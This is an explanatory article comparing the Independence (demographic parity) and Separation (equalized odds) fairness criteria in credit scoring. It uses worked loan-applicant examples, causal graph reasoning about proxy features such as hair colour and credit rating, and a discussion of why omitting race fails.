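# Separation and Independence in credit scoring: what each fairness criterion lets a lending model use, and what it costs

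## The two criteria applied to the same loan applicants

Credit scoring uses a statistical model to estimate whether a loan applicant will repay. The model uses facts about the applicant, such as income, existing debts and past payments, and the lender relies on its output to approve or refuse the loan. Many countries forbid lenders to discriminate on characteristics such as race, sex or age, as the United States does under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974.

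Removing a forbidden characteristic from a lending model achieves little if it can be inferred from the remaining facts, and with enough data it usually can. Researchers have therefore proposed tests that compare a model's results across groups. Two of the best known are Independence and Separation. Independence compares the results for everyone in each group, while Separation compares the groups' repayers and defaulters separately. If one group repays more often than the other, no useful model can satisfy both criteria, so a lender has to choose. The choice affects who gets loans and which facts about an applicant the model may use.

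### Definitions

Three letters are enough to state both criteria, as Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, do:

- A is the protected attribute, for example race or sex. In the examples below it has two values, the favoured group and the disadvantaged group.
- Y is the outcome, meaning what the borrower in fact does: repay or default.
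- R is the prediction, meaning the model's output. It can be a score or a plain decision to approve or refuse.

Independence is the condition that R is statistically independent of A:

R ⊥ A

Knowing an applicant's group is then no help in guessing what the model predicted. For decisions, this comes down to equal approval rates:

P(R = approve | A = favoured) = P(R = approve | A = disadvantaged)

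Independence is also called demographic parity or statistical parity. Its formula does not include Y, the repayment outcome, so a lender can check it without waiting to see who repays.

Separation is the condition that R is independent of A given Y:

R ⊥ A | Y

For decisions this gives two equations, one for each outcome:

P(R = approve | Y = repay, A = favoured) = P(R = approve | Y = repay, A = disadvantaged)

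P(R = approve | Y = default, A = favoured) = P(R = approve | Y = default, A = disadvantaged)

A model's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of repayers it approves, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of defaulters it approves. Some credit analysts treat default as the "positive" result, which swaps the meaning of the two rates. Separation, which most of the machine-learning literature calls equalized odds, requires both rates to be the same in both groups. The favoured group may still get more loans overall, provided the whole difference comes from its having more repayers.

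*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) also defines a weaker version of separation, called equal opportunity, which requires equal approval rates in the two groups only among applicants who would repay. The lender can still approve applicants who would default at different rates in each group.

If R is a score, the conditions are stricter, because they apply to the whole distribution. Independence then requires the two groups to have the same distribution of scores. Separation requires this to hold among repayers and, separately, among defaulters. If a score meets one of these conditions, any decision the lender makes by applying one cutoff to everybody also meets it.

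### Two hundred applicants

Chhun, Fliche and Uri (2026) illustrate the difference between Separation and Independence with a small example in *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector*. They wrote this discussion paper at the ACPR, the French supervisor of banks and insurers, which put it out for consultation in July 2026. It does not state an official ACPR position.

In the example, 200 people apply for a loan, 100 from each group. Of these, 80 in the favoured group and 50 in the disadvantaged group would repay, and the rest would default. A group's base rate is the share of its applicants who would repay, so the base rates are 80% and 50%. A lender that knew who would repay, and faced no fairness criterion, would approve the 130 repayers and refuse the other 70 applicants.

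To satisfy Independence, the lender approves 60 people from each group. All 60 in the favoured group will repay. The disadvantaged group has only 50 repayers, so the lender approves all of them and ten people who will default. To satisfy Separation, the lender uses a model with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups. It then approves 74 people in the favoured group and 50 in the disadvantaged group.

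| Criterion | Group | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved | Approval rate | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Favoured | 60 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 60% | 75% | 0% |
| Independence | Disadvantaged | 50 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 60% | 100% | 20% |
| Separation | Favoured | 72 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 74% | 90% | 10% |
| Separation | Disadvantaged | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 50% | 90% | 10% |

Under Independence, the lender rejects 20 applicants from the favoured group who would have repaid. In the disadvantaged group, everyone who would repay gets a loan, but so do ten people who would default. It is doubtful whether those ten gain, since a loan they cannot repay may leave them over-indebted. The lender also forgoes the profit on the 20 loans it refused and loses money on the ten defaults.

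Under Separation, the lender refuses one in ten repayers in each group, which is eight in the favoured group and five in the disadvantaged group. It makes seven bad loans. Compared with Independence, favoured repayers get 12 more loans and disadvantaged repayers get five fewer, while total approvals in the disadvantaged group fall by ten. Although the lender refuses repayers at the same rate in both groups, it approves 74% of all favoured applicants and 50% of all disadvantaged applicants.

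The table differs from the published example in one cell. Chhun and colleagues give the disadvantaged group's true positive rate under Independence as 40/50, or 80%, but in their scenario the lender approves all 50 of that group's repayers, so the rate is 100%. The gap in true positive rates between the two groups is therefore 25 percentage points, rather than the five implied by the published figures. This correction strengthens their conclusion that Independence favours disadvantaged repayers in this example.

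The comparison has a second problem because the two scenarios assume models of different accuracy. The Independence scenario assumes a lender that can rank applicants perfectly, since it finds 60 repayers in the favoured group without error. The Separation scenario assumes a model that errs one time in ten. Some of the apparent harm from Separation, including the refusal of five repayers in the disadvantaged group, therefore comes from the less accurate model. With perfect ranking, the lender under Separation would approve all 130 repayers and no one else. The true positive rate would be 100% and the false positive rate 0% in both groups, so the criterion would make nobody worse off.

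Unlike Separation, Independence forces the lender to make mistakes even when it ranks applicants perfectly. At any common approval rate between 50% and 80%, it makes 30 mistakes, and only the mix changes. At 80%, all 30 are loans to disadvantaged applicants who default, while at 50%, all 30 are refusals of favoured applicants who would have repaid. A lender that loses much more on a default than it earns on a good loan would prefer 50%. The disadvantaged group would then get the same 50 loans as with no fairness criterion, and the favoured group would get 30 fewer.

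The two criteria can also be compared using the erring model for both. Suppose the lender knows only whether that model approved or refused each applicant. The model approves 74 favoured and 50 disadvantaged applicants, and the lender must approve 60 from each group. It must turn down 14 favoured applicants whom the model approved, nearly all of them repayers. It must also accept ten disadvantaged applicants whom the model refused, and nine in ten of those will default. If the lender picks these people at random, the averages are as follows.

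| Model | Criterion | Repayers refused | Defaulters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect ranking | Independence, 60% approved | 20 | 10 |
| Perfect ranking | Separation | 0 | 0 |
| Errs one time in ten | Independence, 60% approved | 25.6 | 15.6 |
| Errs one time in ten | Separation | 13 | 7 |

A lender with a graded score could choose better than at random, so the third row somewhat overstates the mistakes. Still, in a like-for-like comparison, Independence produces more mistakes than Separation with either model. The example favors Separation in one respect, because it assumes a model that is equally accurate for both groups.

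Chhun and colleagues apply a third criterion, sufficiency, to the same people. It requires Y to be independent of A given R, so that a given prediction corresponds to the same risk in every group. In their scenario, the lender approves 80 favoured and 40 disadvantaged applicants, and 95% of those approved in each group repay. But the lender approves 95% of the favoured applicants who would repay and only 76% of the disadvantaged applicants who would.

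### Why no useful model satisfies both

The conflict between Independence and Separation follows from one line of arithmetic. A group's approvals come partly from its repayers, whom the model approves at the true positive rate, and partly from its defaulters, whom it approves at the false positive rate. Write b for the base rate. Then:

approval rate = TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × b

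Under Separation both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, so their approval rates can differ only if their base rates, b, differ. The gap in approval rates is (TPR − FPR) multiplied by the gap in base rates. Independence requires this gap to be zero, so either the base rates are equal or TPR = FPR. If TPR = FPR, the model approves defaulters at the same rate as repayers, which makes it no better than random selection at identifying who will repay.

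For the 200 applicants, the gap in approval rates is (0.9 − 0.1) × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.24, the difference between 74% and 50%. The same formula confirms the correction to the published example. With a base rate of 50%, a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% would give 50 approvals, but the scenario has 60.

As a model that satisfies Separation gets more accurate, TPR − FPR rises towards 1 and the gap between the groups' approval rates widens, up to the full gap in their base rates. Someone who monitors only approval rates will mistake this improvement for growing unfairness.

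Chhun and colleagues overstate the conflict when they write that no model can satisfy two of the three criteria at once if base rates differ. A lottery satisfies Independence and Separation, and a perfect model satisfies Separation and Sufficiency, though neither exception is of much practical use to a lender.

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) proves the same result and then considers what happens when a lender satisfies one criterion and part of the other. In its invented example, a bank uses a model to decide which mortgage applications its staff will examine. Of 6,000 applicants with long work experience, 2,000 would repay on time, as would 200 of 2,000 young applicants, so the base rates are 33% and 10%.

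One version of the model selects 30% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in each group. It meets both criteria but is no better than choosing applicants at random. A second version has a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 30% in both groups, so it meets Separation, but it selects 43% of the experienced applicants and 34% of the young ones. A third version selects 30% of each group and 70% of the repayers in each group, so it meets Independence and equal opportunity. However, it selects 10% of defaulters in the experienced group and about 26% in the young group.

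So a lender can satisfy Independence and still have equal true positive rates, which is half of Separation, if it accepts different false positive rates. The size of that difference depends on the base rates. Suppose the lender keeps the true positive rate at 90% in both groups of the 200 French applicants, and raises approvals in the disadvantaged group to 74 to match the favoured group. It then approves 45 repayers and 29 defaulters in the disadvantaged group, which gives a false positive rate of 58%, compared with 10% in the favoured group.

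Bargh and colleagues also draw the conflict as a picture. Fix an approval rate q. The pairs of error rates that give a group this approval rate lie on a straight line:

TPR = (1 − 1/b) × FPR + q/b

The slope depends on the base rate, so two groups with different base rates have different lines. These lines cross only at the lottery, where FPR = TPR = q. The further a model is from a lottery, the further apart the two groups' points must be for their approval rates to be equal.

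Two groups can have equal approval rates and very unequal error rates, or the reverse, so it makes sense to look at base rates before relying on Independence as an audit. This matters because auditors often have no record of outcomes and use Independence by default. For example, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has an assessment framework that compares each group's share of the people selected with its share of the population, and Bargh and colleagues show that this test is equivalent to Independence.

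The proof depends on there being only two outcomes. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella et al., 2026) shows that with more than two, Independence and Separation can coexist under very specific conditions. In an invented example, a lender approves 90% of people who will pay on time, 50% of people who will pay late and 10% of people who will default, whatever their group. These borrowers make up 40%, 20% and 40% of applicants in one group and 30%, 40% and 30% in the other. The approval rate is 50% in both groups, but only because the differences in repayment happen to cancel, which a lender could hardly count on.

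### Where the criteria came from

Both criteria are older than machine learning. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, psychologists began to ask whether tests for school and job applicants were fair to Black candidates. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces how their answers anticipated later fairness criteria. In 1971 Richard Darlington defined four possible criteria using correlations. One, a version of Independence, required zero correlation between test scores and group. He called it "starkly simple" and did not dwell on it.

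Another of his criteria, a version of Separation, required the correlation between group and score to equal the correlation between group and outcome multiplied by the correlation between score and outcome. The formula for the approval gap has the same form. The better the test predicts, the more its scores may differ between groups. Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates in 1973, and in 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered equal rates for both outcomes, which together make up Separation. Interest then faded. In 2001, Cole wrote that the research had produced no agreed way to tell whether a test was fair.

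Computer scientists arrived at Independence again around 2009. In *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009), Toon Calders, Faisal Kamiran and Mykola Pechenizkiy consider training data in which the recorded outcomes are tainted, for example because a biased process produced them. A model that learns from such data will repeat the bias, so they looked for the most accurate model whose predictions are independent of the attribute in question. Calders and Sicco Verwer applied the idea to a simple family of models under the name "discrimination-free classification". The abstract in TU Delft's *Test of Time Award for CYS paper* (2020) gives the same reason for this approach, with gender and racial discrimination as examples.

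In that setting, it makes sense to leave Y out of the criterion because nobody trusts Y. Lending is partly different because a record of who repaid describes what borrowers did, whereas a record of who got hired describes what an employer decided. Bargh and colleagues therefore consider it realistic to treat repayment as an objective outcome, but they see a need for caution with hiring decisions.

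Hardt and colleagues introduced Separation to machine learning, starting from two objections to Independence. The first is that Independence restricts only the share of each group that the lender approves. Among the 200 applicants, a lender could approve the 60 safest people in the favoured group and 60 people at random in the disadvantaged group. About half of the second 60 would default, and Independence would still hold. This can happen unintentionally if the lender has little data on one group and predicts badly for it. Separation rules it out because it requires equal false positive rates, and here they would be 0% and 60%.

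Their second objection is that Independence forbids even a perfect prediction if the groups' repayment rates differ. Approving exactly the 130 applicants who would repay means approving 80% of one group and 50% of the other, but Independence requires equal approval rates. Separation always permits a perfect prediction.

They also proposed a way to make an existing model meet their criterion. The lender trains its model as usual and then adjusts the output. If the model makes yes-or-no predictions, the adjustment sets four probabilities, which are the chances of approval after a yes and after a no in each group. The lender chooses the probabilities that minimize its losses while making the true and false positive rates equal across groups. It needs past data on predictions, groups and outcomes to find these probabilities, but only the model's prediction and the applicant's group to apply them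 to a new applicant.

In a variation on the French example, the model keeps its rates of 90% and 10% in the favoured group but does worse in the disadvantaged group, with 80% and 20%. The lender cannot make the disadvantaged group's verdicts more accurate by adjusting them, because the model lacks the necessary information. To equalise the rates, it has to make the favoured group's verdicts less accurate. If it counts both kinds of mistake equally, its best option is to reverse one in eight of the favoured group's verdicts at random, which brings that group's rates to 80% and 20%. Mistakes in the favoured group double from 10 to 20, and no one in the disadvantaged group is better off.

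Hardt and colleagues see a benefit in this, because the lender now loses money through its poor predictions about the disadvantaged group and can stop the loss by collecting better data on them. That is a reasonable hope if better data exist and the lender can afford to collect them. If better data do not exist, the favoured group's extra refusals are permanent.

The repair doesn't change the facts that went into the model, and neither criterion includes them. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious", because whether a model meets them depends only on how A, Y and R occur together. They count this as an advantage, since outsiders can often see a lender's scores but not its model. But they also prove that two models can look identical in A, Y and R even though one uses information in a way that seems fair and the other does not. Baer and colleagues consider this a serious fault,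 because many people's ideas of fairness concern what kind of information a lender used.

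## How a loan feature carries information about group

Baer and colleagues examine what kind of information a lender uses by drawing a graph of a loan. It has five variables: the applicant's race, whether she repays, and three features that a model could take as inputs. These are her hair colour, her credit rating and the loan's interest rate. The whole graph fits on one line:

hair colour ← race → credit rating → repayment ← interest rate

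An arrow runs from one variable to another that it influences. Each variable also has causes outside the graph, so the arrows into it do not fully determine its value. Repayment, for example, can also depend on illness or job loss. The arrows never form a loop, which is why statisticians call this a directed acyclic graph.

The missing arrows are also assumptions. They mean that hair colour has no influence on repayment, that race has no influence on the interest rate, and that race influences repayment only through the credit rating.

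The arrow from race to credit rating could have more than one explanation. Gillis (2022), in *Input Fallacy*, separates "biased world" inputs from "biased measurement" inputs. The first kind correctly records a disadvantage that arose elsewhere, such as low pay caused by discrimination at work. The second kind measures the person inaccurately. The FICO score, a standard US credit score, may do this because it counts mortgage payments but not on-time rent payments, which are more common among minorities. Gillis adds that it is often impossible to tell from the data which kind of bias is present. In the graph, though, the rating is not a biased measurement, because people with the same rating are equally likely to repay whatever their race.

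### A population that fits the graph

Some invented numbers make the graph easier to follow. Suppose the favoured and disadvantaged groups are equal in size and differ as follows.

| | Favoured | Disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|
| High credit rating | 80% | 40% |
| Hair type 1 | 70% | 20% |
| Low interest rate | 50% | 50% |

Within each group, the three features are unrelated to one another. An applicant's chance of repaying depends only on the rating and the interest rate.

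| | Low interest rate | High interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| High credit rating | 95% | 85% |
| Low credit rating | 70% | 40% |

Half the people at each rating get the low interest rate, so 90% of those with a high rating repay and 55% of those with a low one. The base rates follow:

Favoured: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 55% = 83%

Disadvantaged: 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 55% = 69%

### Open and blocked paths

A path is any sequence of arrows that joins two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Knowing one variable helps to predict the other if the path is open, but no information passes along a blocked path. Holding a variable fixed means comparing only people who have the same value of it. This can block an open path or open a blocked one, depending on how the arrows meet at that variable.

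- **Race → credit rating → repayment.** This path is open, and it produces the gap between 83% and 69%. Holding the rating fixed blocks it: among people with a high rating, 90% of each group repay.
- **Hair colour ← race → credit rating.** This path is also open. Hair type 1 is found in 53% of people with a high rating and 33% of people with a low one, because both hair type 1 and high ratings are more common in the favoured group. Holding race fixed blocks the path: in the favoured group, the figure is 70% at either rating.
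- **Credit rating → repayment ← interest rate.** This path is blocked. A high rating is equally common, at 60%, among people with low and high interest rates. Holding repayment fixed opens the path.

Repayment is a collider, a variable with two separate causes, here interest rate and credit rating. The two causes are unrelated in the whole population but related among people with the same outcome. Among people who defaulted, 20% of those with a low interest rate had a high credit rating, compared with 27% of those with a high interest rate. Among people who repaid, the figures were 67% and 76%. When someone defaults despite a low interest rate, a low credit rating is a likely explanation. Holding fixed a consequence of the collider, such as a letter from a debt collector, also makes the two causes related.

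A longer path is blocked if it is blocked at any point. If every path between two variables is blocked, the graph implies that they are statistically independent. A reader can therefore use the graph to check a fairness criterion. Independence requires race and the prediction to be statistically independent with nothing held fixed, while Separation requires them to be independent with repayment, a collider, held fixed.

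The reverse inference, from an open path to a statistical relationship, needs one more assumption, called faithfulness, which rules out open paths whose effects cancel exactly. In an example from Baer and colleagues, a variable T raises U by 3 units and V by 2, and W equals −2U + 3V. T then changes W by −6 through U and by +6 through V, so T and W look unrelated even though two open paths connect them.

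Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness*, treat faithfulness as a standard assumption, which is reasonable for facts that nobody planned. But predictions are designed, and Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, point out that violations of faithfulness emerge naturally in the design of predictors. A lender chooses how much weight each input gets, so it can make two paths cancel on purpose.

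### Three kinds of feature

The next table shows how well each feature predicts repayment in the invented population, and how much it reveals about group.

| Feature | Repay, everyone | Repay, favoured | Repay, disadvantaged | Share who are favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair type 1 | 79.9% | 83% | 69% | 78% |
| Hair type 2 | 72.8% | 83% | 69% | 27% |
| High credit rating | 90% | 90% | 90% | 67% |
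| Low credit rating | 55% | 55% | 55% | 25% |
| Low interest rate | 85% | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| High interest rate | 67% | 76% | 58% | 50% |

Hair colour is a spurious feature. People with hair type 1 repay more often, so a lender might think it useful, but within each group hair type makes no difference. The gap of seven points comes entirely from the mix of groups:

Hair type 1: 0.778 × 83% + 0.222 × 69% = 79.9%

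Hair type 2: 0.273 × 83% + 0.727 × 69% = 72.8%

A lender that uses hair colour is therefore using a blurred record of race.

The credit rating is an informative feature, because it separates good risks from bad ones within each group, by 35 points. It is also linked to race. The interest rate is informative too, and it reveals nothing about race, since half of each group gets the low rate. (Baer and colleagues once write "hair color" where they mean the interest rate, as the symbol beside it shows.)

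The assumption that the interest rate is unrelated to race is unrealistic, because real lenders base interest rates on credit ratings and other measures of risk. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited a US online lender whose software sets prices to earn a higher return on riskier loans, and found that the lender's average target return was higher for Black and Hispanic borrowers than for white ones. A realistic graph would have an arrow from credit rating to interest rate, and the interest rate would then carry information about race. A real feature unrelated to race would be hard to find, since Gillis notes that most inputs to credit pricing correlate with some protected attribute. The interest rate is still a useful test case, because if a fairness criterion bars it under this assumption, the reason cannot be that it reveals race.

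US regulators distinguish features in a similar way. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, cites the Federal Reserve's definition of a proxy, which must predict the outcome only through its association with a group. Hair colour meets this definition, but the credit rating does not. Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, objects that applying the definition requires outcome data, and that a feature could be a proxy in one prediction task but not in another. He proposes measuring only how strongly a feature's most revealing value indicates membership of a group.

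In the invented population, that measure would not correctly distinguish hair colour from credit rating. A low rating is three times as common in the disadvantaged group as in the favoured one (60% against 20%), while hair type 2 is 2.7 times as common (80% against 30%). The rating therefore looks like the stronger proxy for membership of the disadvantaged group. Sharma recognises that credit scores are accepted even though they differ between groups, and suggests using such features as reference points for how strong a link to allow. But here any limit that allows the rating also allows hair colour, and the difference between them appears only in the repayment figures.

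People who agree on every number in the table can still disagree about whether a lender should use an informative feature such as a credit rating. Kilbertus and colleagues call a variable "resolving" if the protected attribute influences it in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. Their example is a study of admissions at Berkeley, where women had a slightly higher admission rate than men within departments but a lower rate overall, because they applied to more competitive departments. Someone who accepts the choice of department as the applicant's own will see no discrimination in the overall gap. For loans, Galhotra and colleagues put the type and length of the loan in a similar category, because these reflect the applicant's preferences, but not income or education.

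### Why leaving race out fails

The simplest way to try to stop a model from using race is to remove race from its inputs, which is called fairness through unawareness. This fails in the invented population, in a way that depends on what else the lender knows.

People with the same credit rating repay equally often in both groups, so race adds nothing to the prediction once the lender knows the rating. The most accurate model therefore makes the same prediction for each applicant with or without race. On average, it predicts 83% repayment for the favoured group and 69% for the disadvantaged group.

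If the lender has no credit ratings but records hair colour, the model uses hair colour as a substitute for race. With race as an input, it would predict an 83% chance of repayment for the favoured group and 69% for the disadvantaged group. Without race, it predicts 79.9% for applicants with hair type 1 and 72.8% for those with hair type 2. The average prediction is then 77.8% for the favoured group and 74.2% for the disadvantaged group, so about a quarter of the 14-point gap remains. The model also treats members of the same group differently for no good reason. Disadvantaged applicants with hair type 1 get a higher prediction than those with hair type 2, although both have a 69% chance of repaying.

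Legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst call such cases "redundant encodings", in which other data happen to record membership of a protected group. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) applies their idea to a bank that trains a model on 20 years of loans without recording skin colour. Removing the inputs that reveal skin colour as well would discard useful information, because many of them are relevant to repayment.

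It is also hard to find every feature that carries information about group, because several weak clues can combine into a strong one. A common measure of how well a model guesses someone's group is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, with ties counted as half. Guessing blindly gives 0.5 and perfect knowledge gives 1. In the invented population, the AUC for guessing group is 0.70 from the credit rating, 0.75 from hair colour and 0.83 from both together.

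Gillis used Boston mortgage data that economists had studied in the 1990s to predict whether borrowers were older or younger than the local median age, with an AUC of 0.84, and to predict their marital status, with an AUC of 0.90. When she removed race and the ten inputs most correlated with it from a model of default, the gap in predicted risk between white and non-white borrowers narrowed but did not close.

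Gillis also reports that ordinary loan data identify Black borrowers better than postal areas, the textbook proxy for race, do. But the printed AUCs are 0.79 for the loan data and 0.86 for postal areas, which contradicts the claim. The two figures may have been swapped, so this result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

Gender was much harder to recover from a dataset of 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) predicted it with an AUC of at most 0.65. Their models did better with age and marital status among the inputs than with financial data alone, so credit limits and bills by themselves reveal less than that figure suggests. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) studied a model trained on the Taiwanese data. They recovered a customer's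 group with an AUC of about 0.63 from the intermediate values the model computes before producing a score.

Chhun and colleagues consider unawareness largely obsolete because AI models can reconstruct the missing attribute from many correlated inputs. The Taiwanese results show that this reconstruction can be quite poor, but a model can reproduce a bias without correctly identifying each person's group. *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (2024) demonstrates this by adding an artificial bias against Hispanic and Latino applicants to real data on mortgage decisions. A model trained on the altered decisions reproduced the bias, although it saw only standard underwriting variables and not ethnicity.

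In the loan graph, a biased decision adds an arrow directly from race to the outcome. Hair colour is then connected to the outcome by a path that goes through race but not through the credit rating. Holding the rating fixed no longer blocks every path, so hair colour improves the prediction even for a lender that knows the rating.

However, recovering group from a model does not prove that the model is unfair. Navya and colleagues found that men and women had similar approval rates and error rates in all twelve of their models, but still concluded that the models were biased because gender was recoverable. Parikh and colleagues reject that inference. A model may contain only information relevant to its task and still reveal group, because the relevant facts differ between groups. The credit rating in the invented population is an example. It gives an AUC of 0.70 for group, higher than either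 Taiwanese figure, yet everything it indicates about repayment is true of both groups.

Coots and colleagues show that leaving out race and gender can skew a model's risk estimates when the other inputs reveal them only in part. They had data on about 80,000 personal loans, including every input the lender used, and estimated each borrower's race and gender from names. They trained one model to predict default without race and gender and another with them. Overall accuracy barely differed, with AUCs of 0.665 and 0.667, but the model without them underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of women. If the other inputs had fully revealed race and gender, the model could have avoided these errors without being given either.

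This result also casts doubt on the graph's assumption that race affects repayment only through the credit rating. Black and white borrowers with the same recorded finances defaulted at different rates, so some other path must connect race to repayment. Coots and colleagues suggest that groups may differ in how much informal financial help they can get in a crisis, but they do not test this.

Leaving out race and gender favoured Black borrowers and disadvantaged women at this lender. With both included, the approval rate would fall by three percentage points for Black applicants and rise by 1.5 points for women. Leaving out race can also disadvantage a racial minority. Gillis simulates a population in which colleges discriminate against minority applicants, so not having attended college is less informative about a minority borrower's ability. A model that uses race can account for this and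 predicts more similar risks for the two groups than a model that does not.

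## What Independence lets a model use

Under Independence, a lender may use a feature only in a way that gives the model's predictions the same distribution in both groups, however well the feature predicts repayment. Baer and colleagues apply this test to the three features in the loan graph, and the invented population provides a numerical example of their conclusions.

Independence lets a model use the interest rate without adjustment. Half of each group gets the low rate, so a lender that approves exactly those people approves 50% of each group. Independence does not hold repayment fixed, so the path from race to the interest rate stays blocked. Of the people approved, 85% would repay, compared with 76% of all applicants.

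Using hair colour violates Independence, because approving everyone with hair type 1 means approving 70% of the favoured group and 20% of the disadvantaged group. The lender could remove the link to race by comparing each person's hair only with that of their own group, but hair would then not help predict repayment, since people with either hair type repay equally often within a group.

The raw credit rating also fails Independence, because approving everyone with a high rating means approving 80% of one group and 40% of the other. Unlike hair colour, though, the rating is still useful once the lender removes its dependence on race. Baer and colleagues do this by splitting the rating into a part that depends on race and a part that does not, and letting the model use only the second. In effect, the lender rates each applicant relative to others of the same race.

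Equalising approval rates is clumsy when the rating has only two levels. To approve 60% of each group, the lender would approve three-quarters of the high-rated applicants in the favoured group. In the disadvantaged group, it would approve all the high-rated applicants and a third of the low-rated ones. The correction is easier to see on a finer scale.

### Ratings relative to one's own group

Suppose now that ratings follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, in each group. The variance is 1 in both groups, but the mean is 3 in the favoured group and 1 in the disadvantaged group. The groups are equal in size. The outcome is the amount repaid, which equals the rating plus noise, meaning chance events that average zero and have a variance of 1:

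rating = group mean + personal part

amount repaid = rating + noise

With no fairness criterion, the best prediction is the rating itself. Its only errors come from the noise, so the mean squared error is 1.0. But the average prediction is then 3 in one group and 1 in the other, which violates Independence. To satisfy it, the lender subtracts the full group mean and adds back the overall mean of 2:

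prediction = rating − group mean + 2

Predictions in both groups now follow the same bell curve, so the lender approves the same share of each group at any single cutoff. If the lender subtracted only half of each group's mean, the groups' mean predictions would still differ by 1.

If two applicants are both rated 2, the lender predicts that the disadvantaged applicant will repay 2 − 1 + 2 = 3 and the favoured applicant 2 − 3 + 2 = 1. Each will actually repay 2 on average. The correction makes every prediction one unit too high in the disadvantaged group and one unit too low in the favoured group, which raises the mean squared error from 1.0 to 2.0. Using the relative rating is still more accurate than predicting 2 for everybody, which would also satisfy Independence but have an error of 3.0.

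If the groups' ratings also differed in spread, subtracting the group mean would not be enough. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, gives a version that also divides by the group's standard deviation. He notes that such corrections can work by cancellation. In this example, belonging to the disadvantaged group lowers the rating by 2 on average, and the correction raises the prediction by 2. This cancellation deliberately violates faithfulness, the assumption that open paths do not cancel exactly.

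Silva shows that reading a relative rating as the rating the applicant would have had in the other group requires a further assumption. Someone one point above the disadvantaged group's average might not have been one point above the favoured group's average had she belonged to it. Data on ratings and race cannot show whether she would have been, because each person appears in only one group.

### Accurate ratings and biased ratings

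The correction reduces accuracy in this example because the ratings are accurate. Two people with the same rating repay the same amount on average, whatever their race. Baer and colleagues say the correction should then be understood as a special adjustment in favour of a group. A lender or legislature may have good reasons to want one, but cannot defend it as fixing a faulty rating.

They also describe a world in which the rating is at fault. Race shifts the rating but has no effect on repayment, which depends only on the personal part:

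amount repaid = 2 + personal part + noise

Both groups now repay 2 on average, so the gap in their ratings is entirely distortion. Subtracting each group's mean removes the distortion and leaves only the noise. The mean squared errors in the two worlds are as follows.

| | Rating taken at face value | Rating relative to own group |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate rating | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Racially biased rating | 2.0 | 1.0 |

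Independence requires the same correction in both worlds because it depends only on the joint distribution of ratings and race, which is the same in each. The worlds differ only in repayment, which averages 3 and 1 for the two groups in the first world and 2 for both groups in the second. A lender with trustworthy repayment records can therefore find out which world it is in, but Independence does not use those records.

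*On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) discusses a framework by Sorelle Friedler and colleagues that names similar positions. "What You See Is What You Get" is the view that the data measure people accurately. "We're All Equal" is the view that the groups do not really differ, so any gap in the data is a measurement error. The framework rules out Independence under the first view and recommends it only if the measurements are biased and the groups are truly equal.

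*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) says that neither view is likely to be exactly true, and proposes a range of intermediate views that differ in how biased they assume the data are. If half the gap in the ratings were real, for instance, the most accurate correction would remove only the other half. The full correction and no correction would then each have an error of 1.25.

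Evidence on US credit scores fits the biased-rating world poorly. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) linked credit-bureau and census data for the whole population. They found large racial gaps in scores, mainly from differences in missed payments that emerge in young adulthood. The Census Bureau's version of the paper reports that Black borrowers fall behind more often than other borrowers with the same score. If the scores exaggerated the difference in risk, Black borrowers would fall behind less often.

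The Minneapolis Fed's *Why do some people pay loans on time?* reports that, at a score of 650, Hispanic borrowers are about five percentage points more likely than white borrowers to become delinquent, and Asian borrowers about eight points less likely. It also finds that among 25-year-olds with spotless past and future repayment records, Black consumers have an average score more than 30 points below that of white consumers, which seems to point the other way. But an accurate score could produce this gap if the groups differ in average risk, so the gap does not prove that the scores exaggerate the difference in risk.

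An accurate rating can still reflect an injustice, as Gillis's "biased world" inputs do. Hertweck and colleagues add this case to Friedler's framework by distinguishing the potential people are born with from the abilities they later develop. Correcting such a rating will make it less accurate, but someone may think the correction is worth the lost accuracy.

This suggests imposing Independence if and only if the gap comes from injustice or mismeasurement. Hertweck and colleagues reject this as a general rule because of two counterexamples, and conclude that whether the gap is just does not by itself settle whether to impose Independence. Lending gives a further reason for caution, because a disadvantaged applicant whose predicted repayment is raised from 2 to 3 can still repay only 2 on average, however unjust the reason.

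### What happens when race is withheld

The lender cannot subtract a group's mean without knowing which group the applicant belongs to. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024) points out that the law may forbid using the attribute directly, or the lender may not have it when it makes the prediction. But if past data include race, the lender can still design a rule that equalizes the groups' average predictions without taking race as an input. The rule needs a stand-in for race, such as hair colour.

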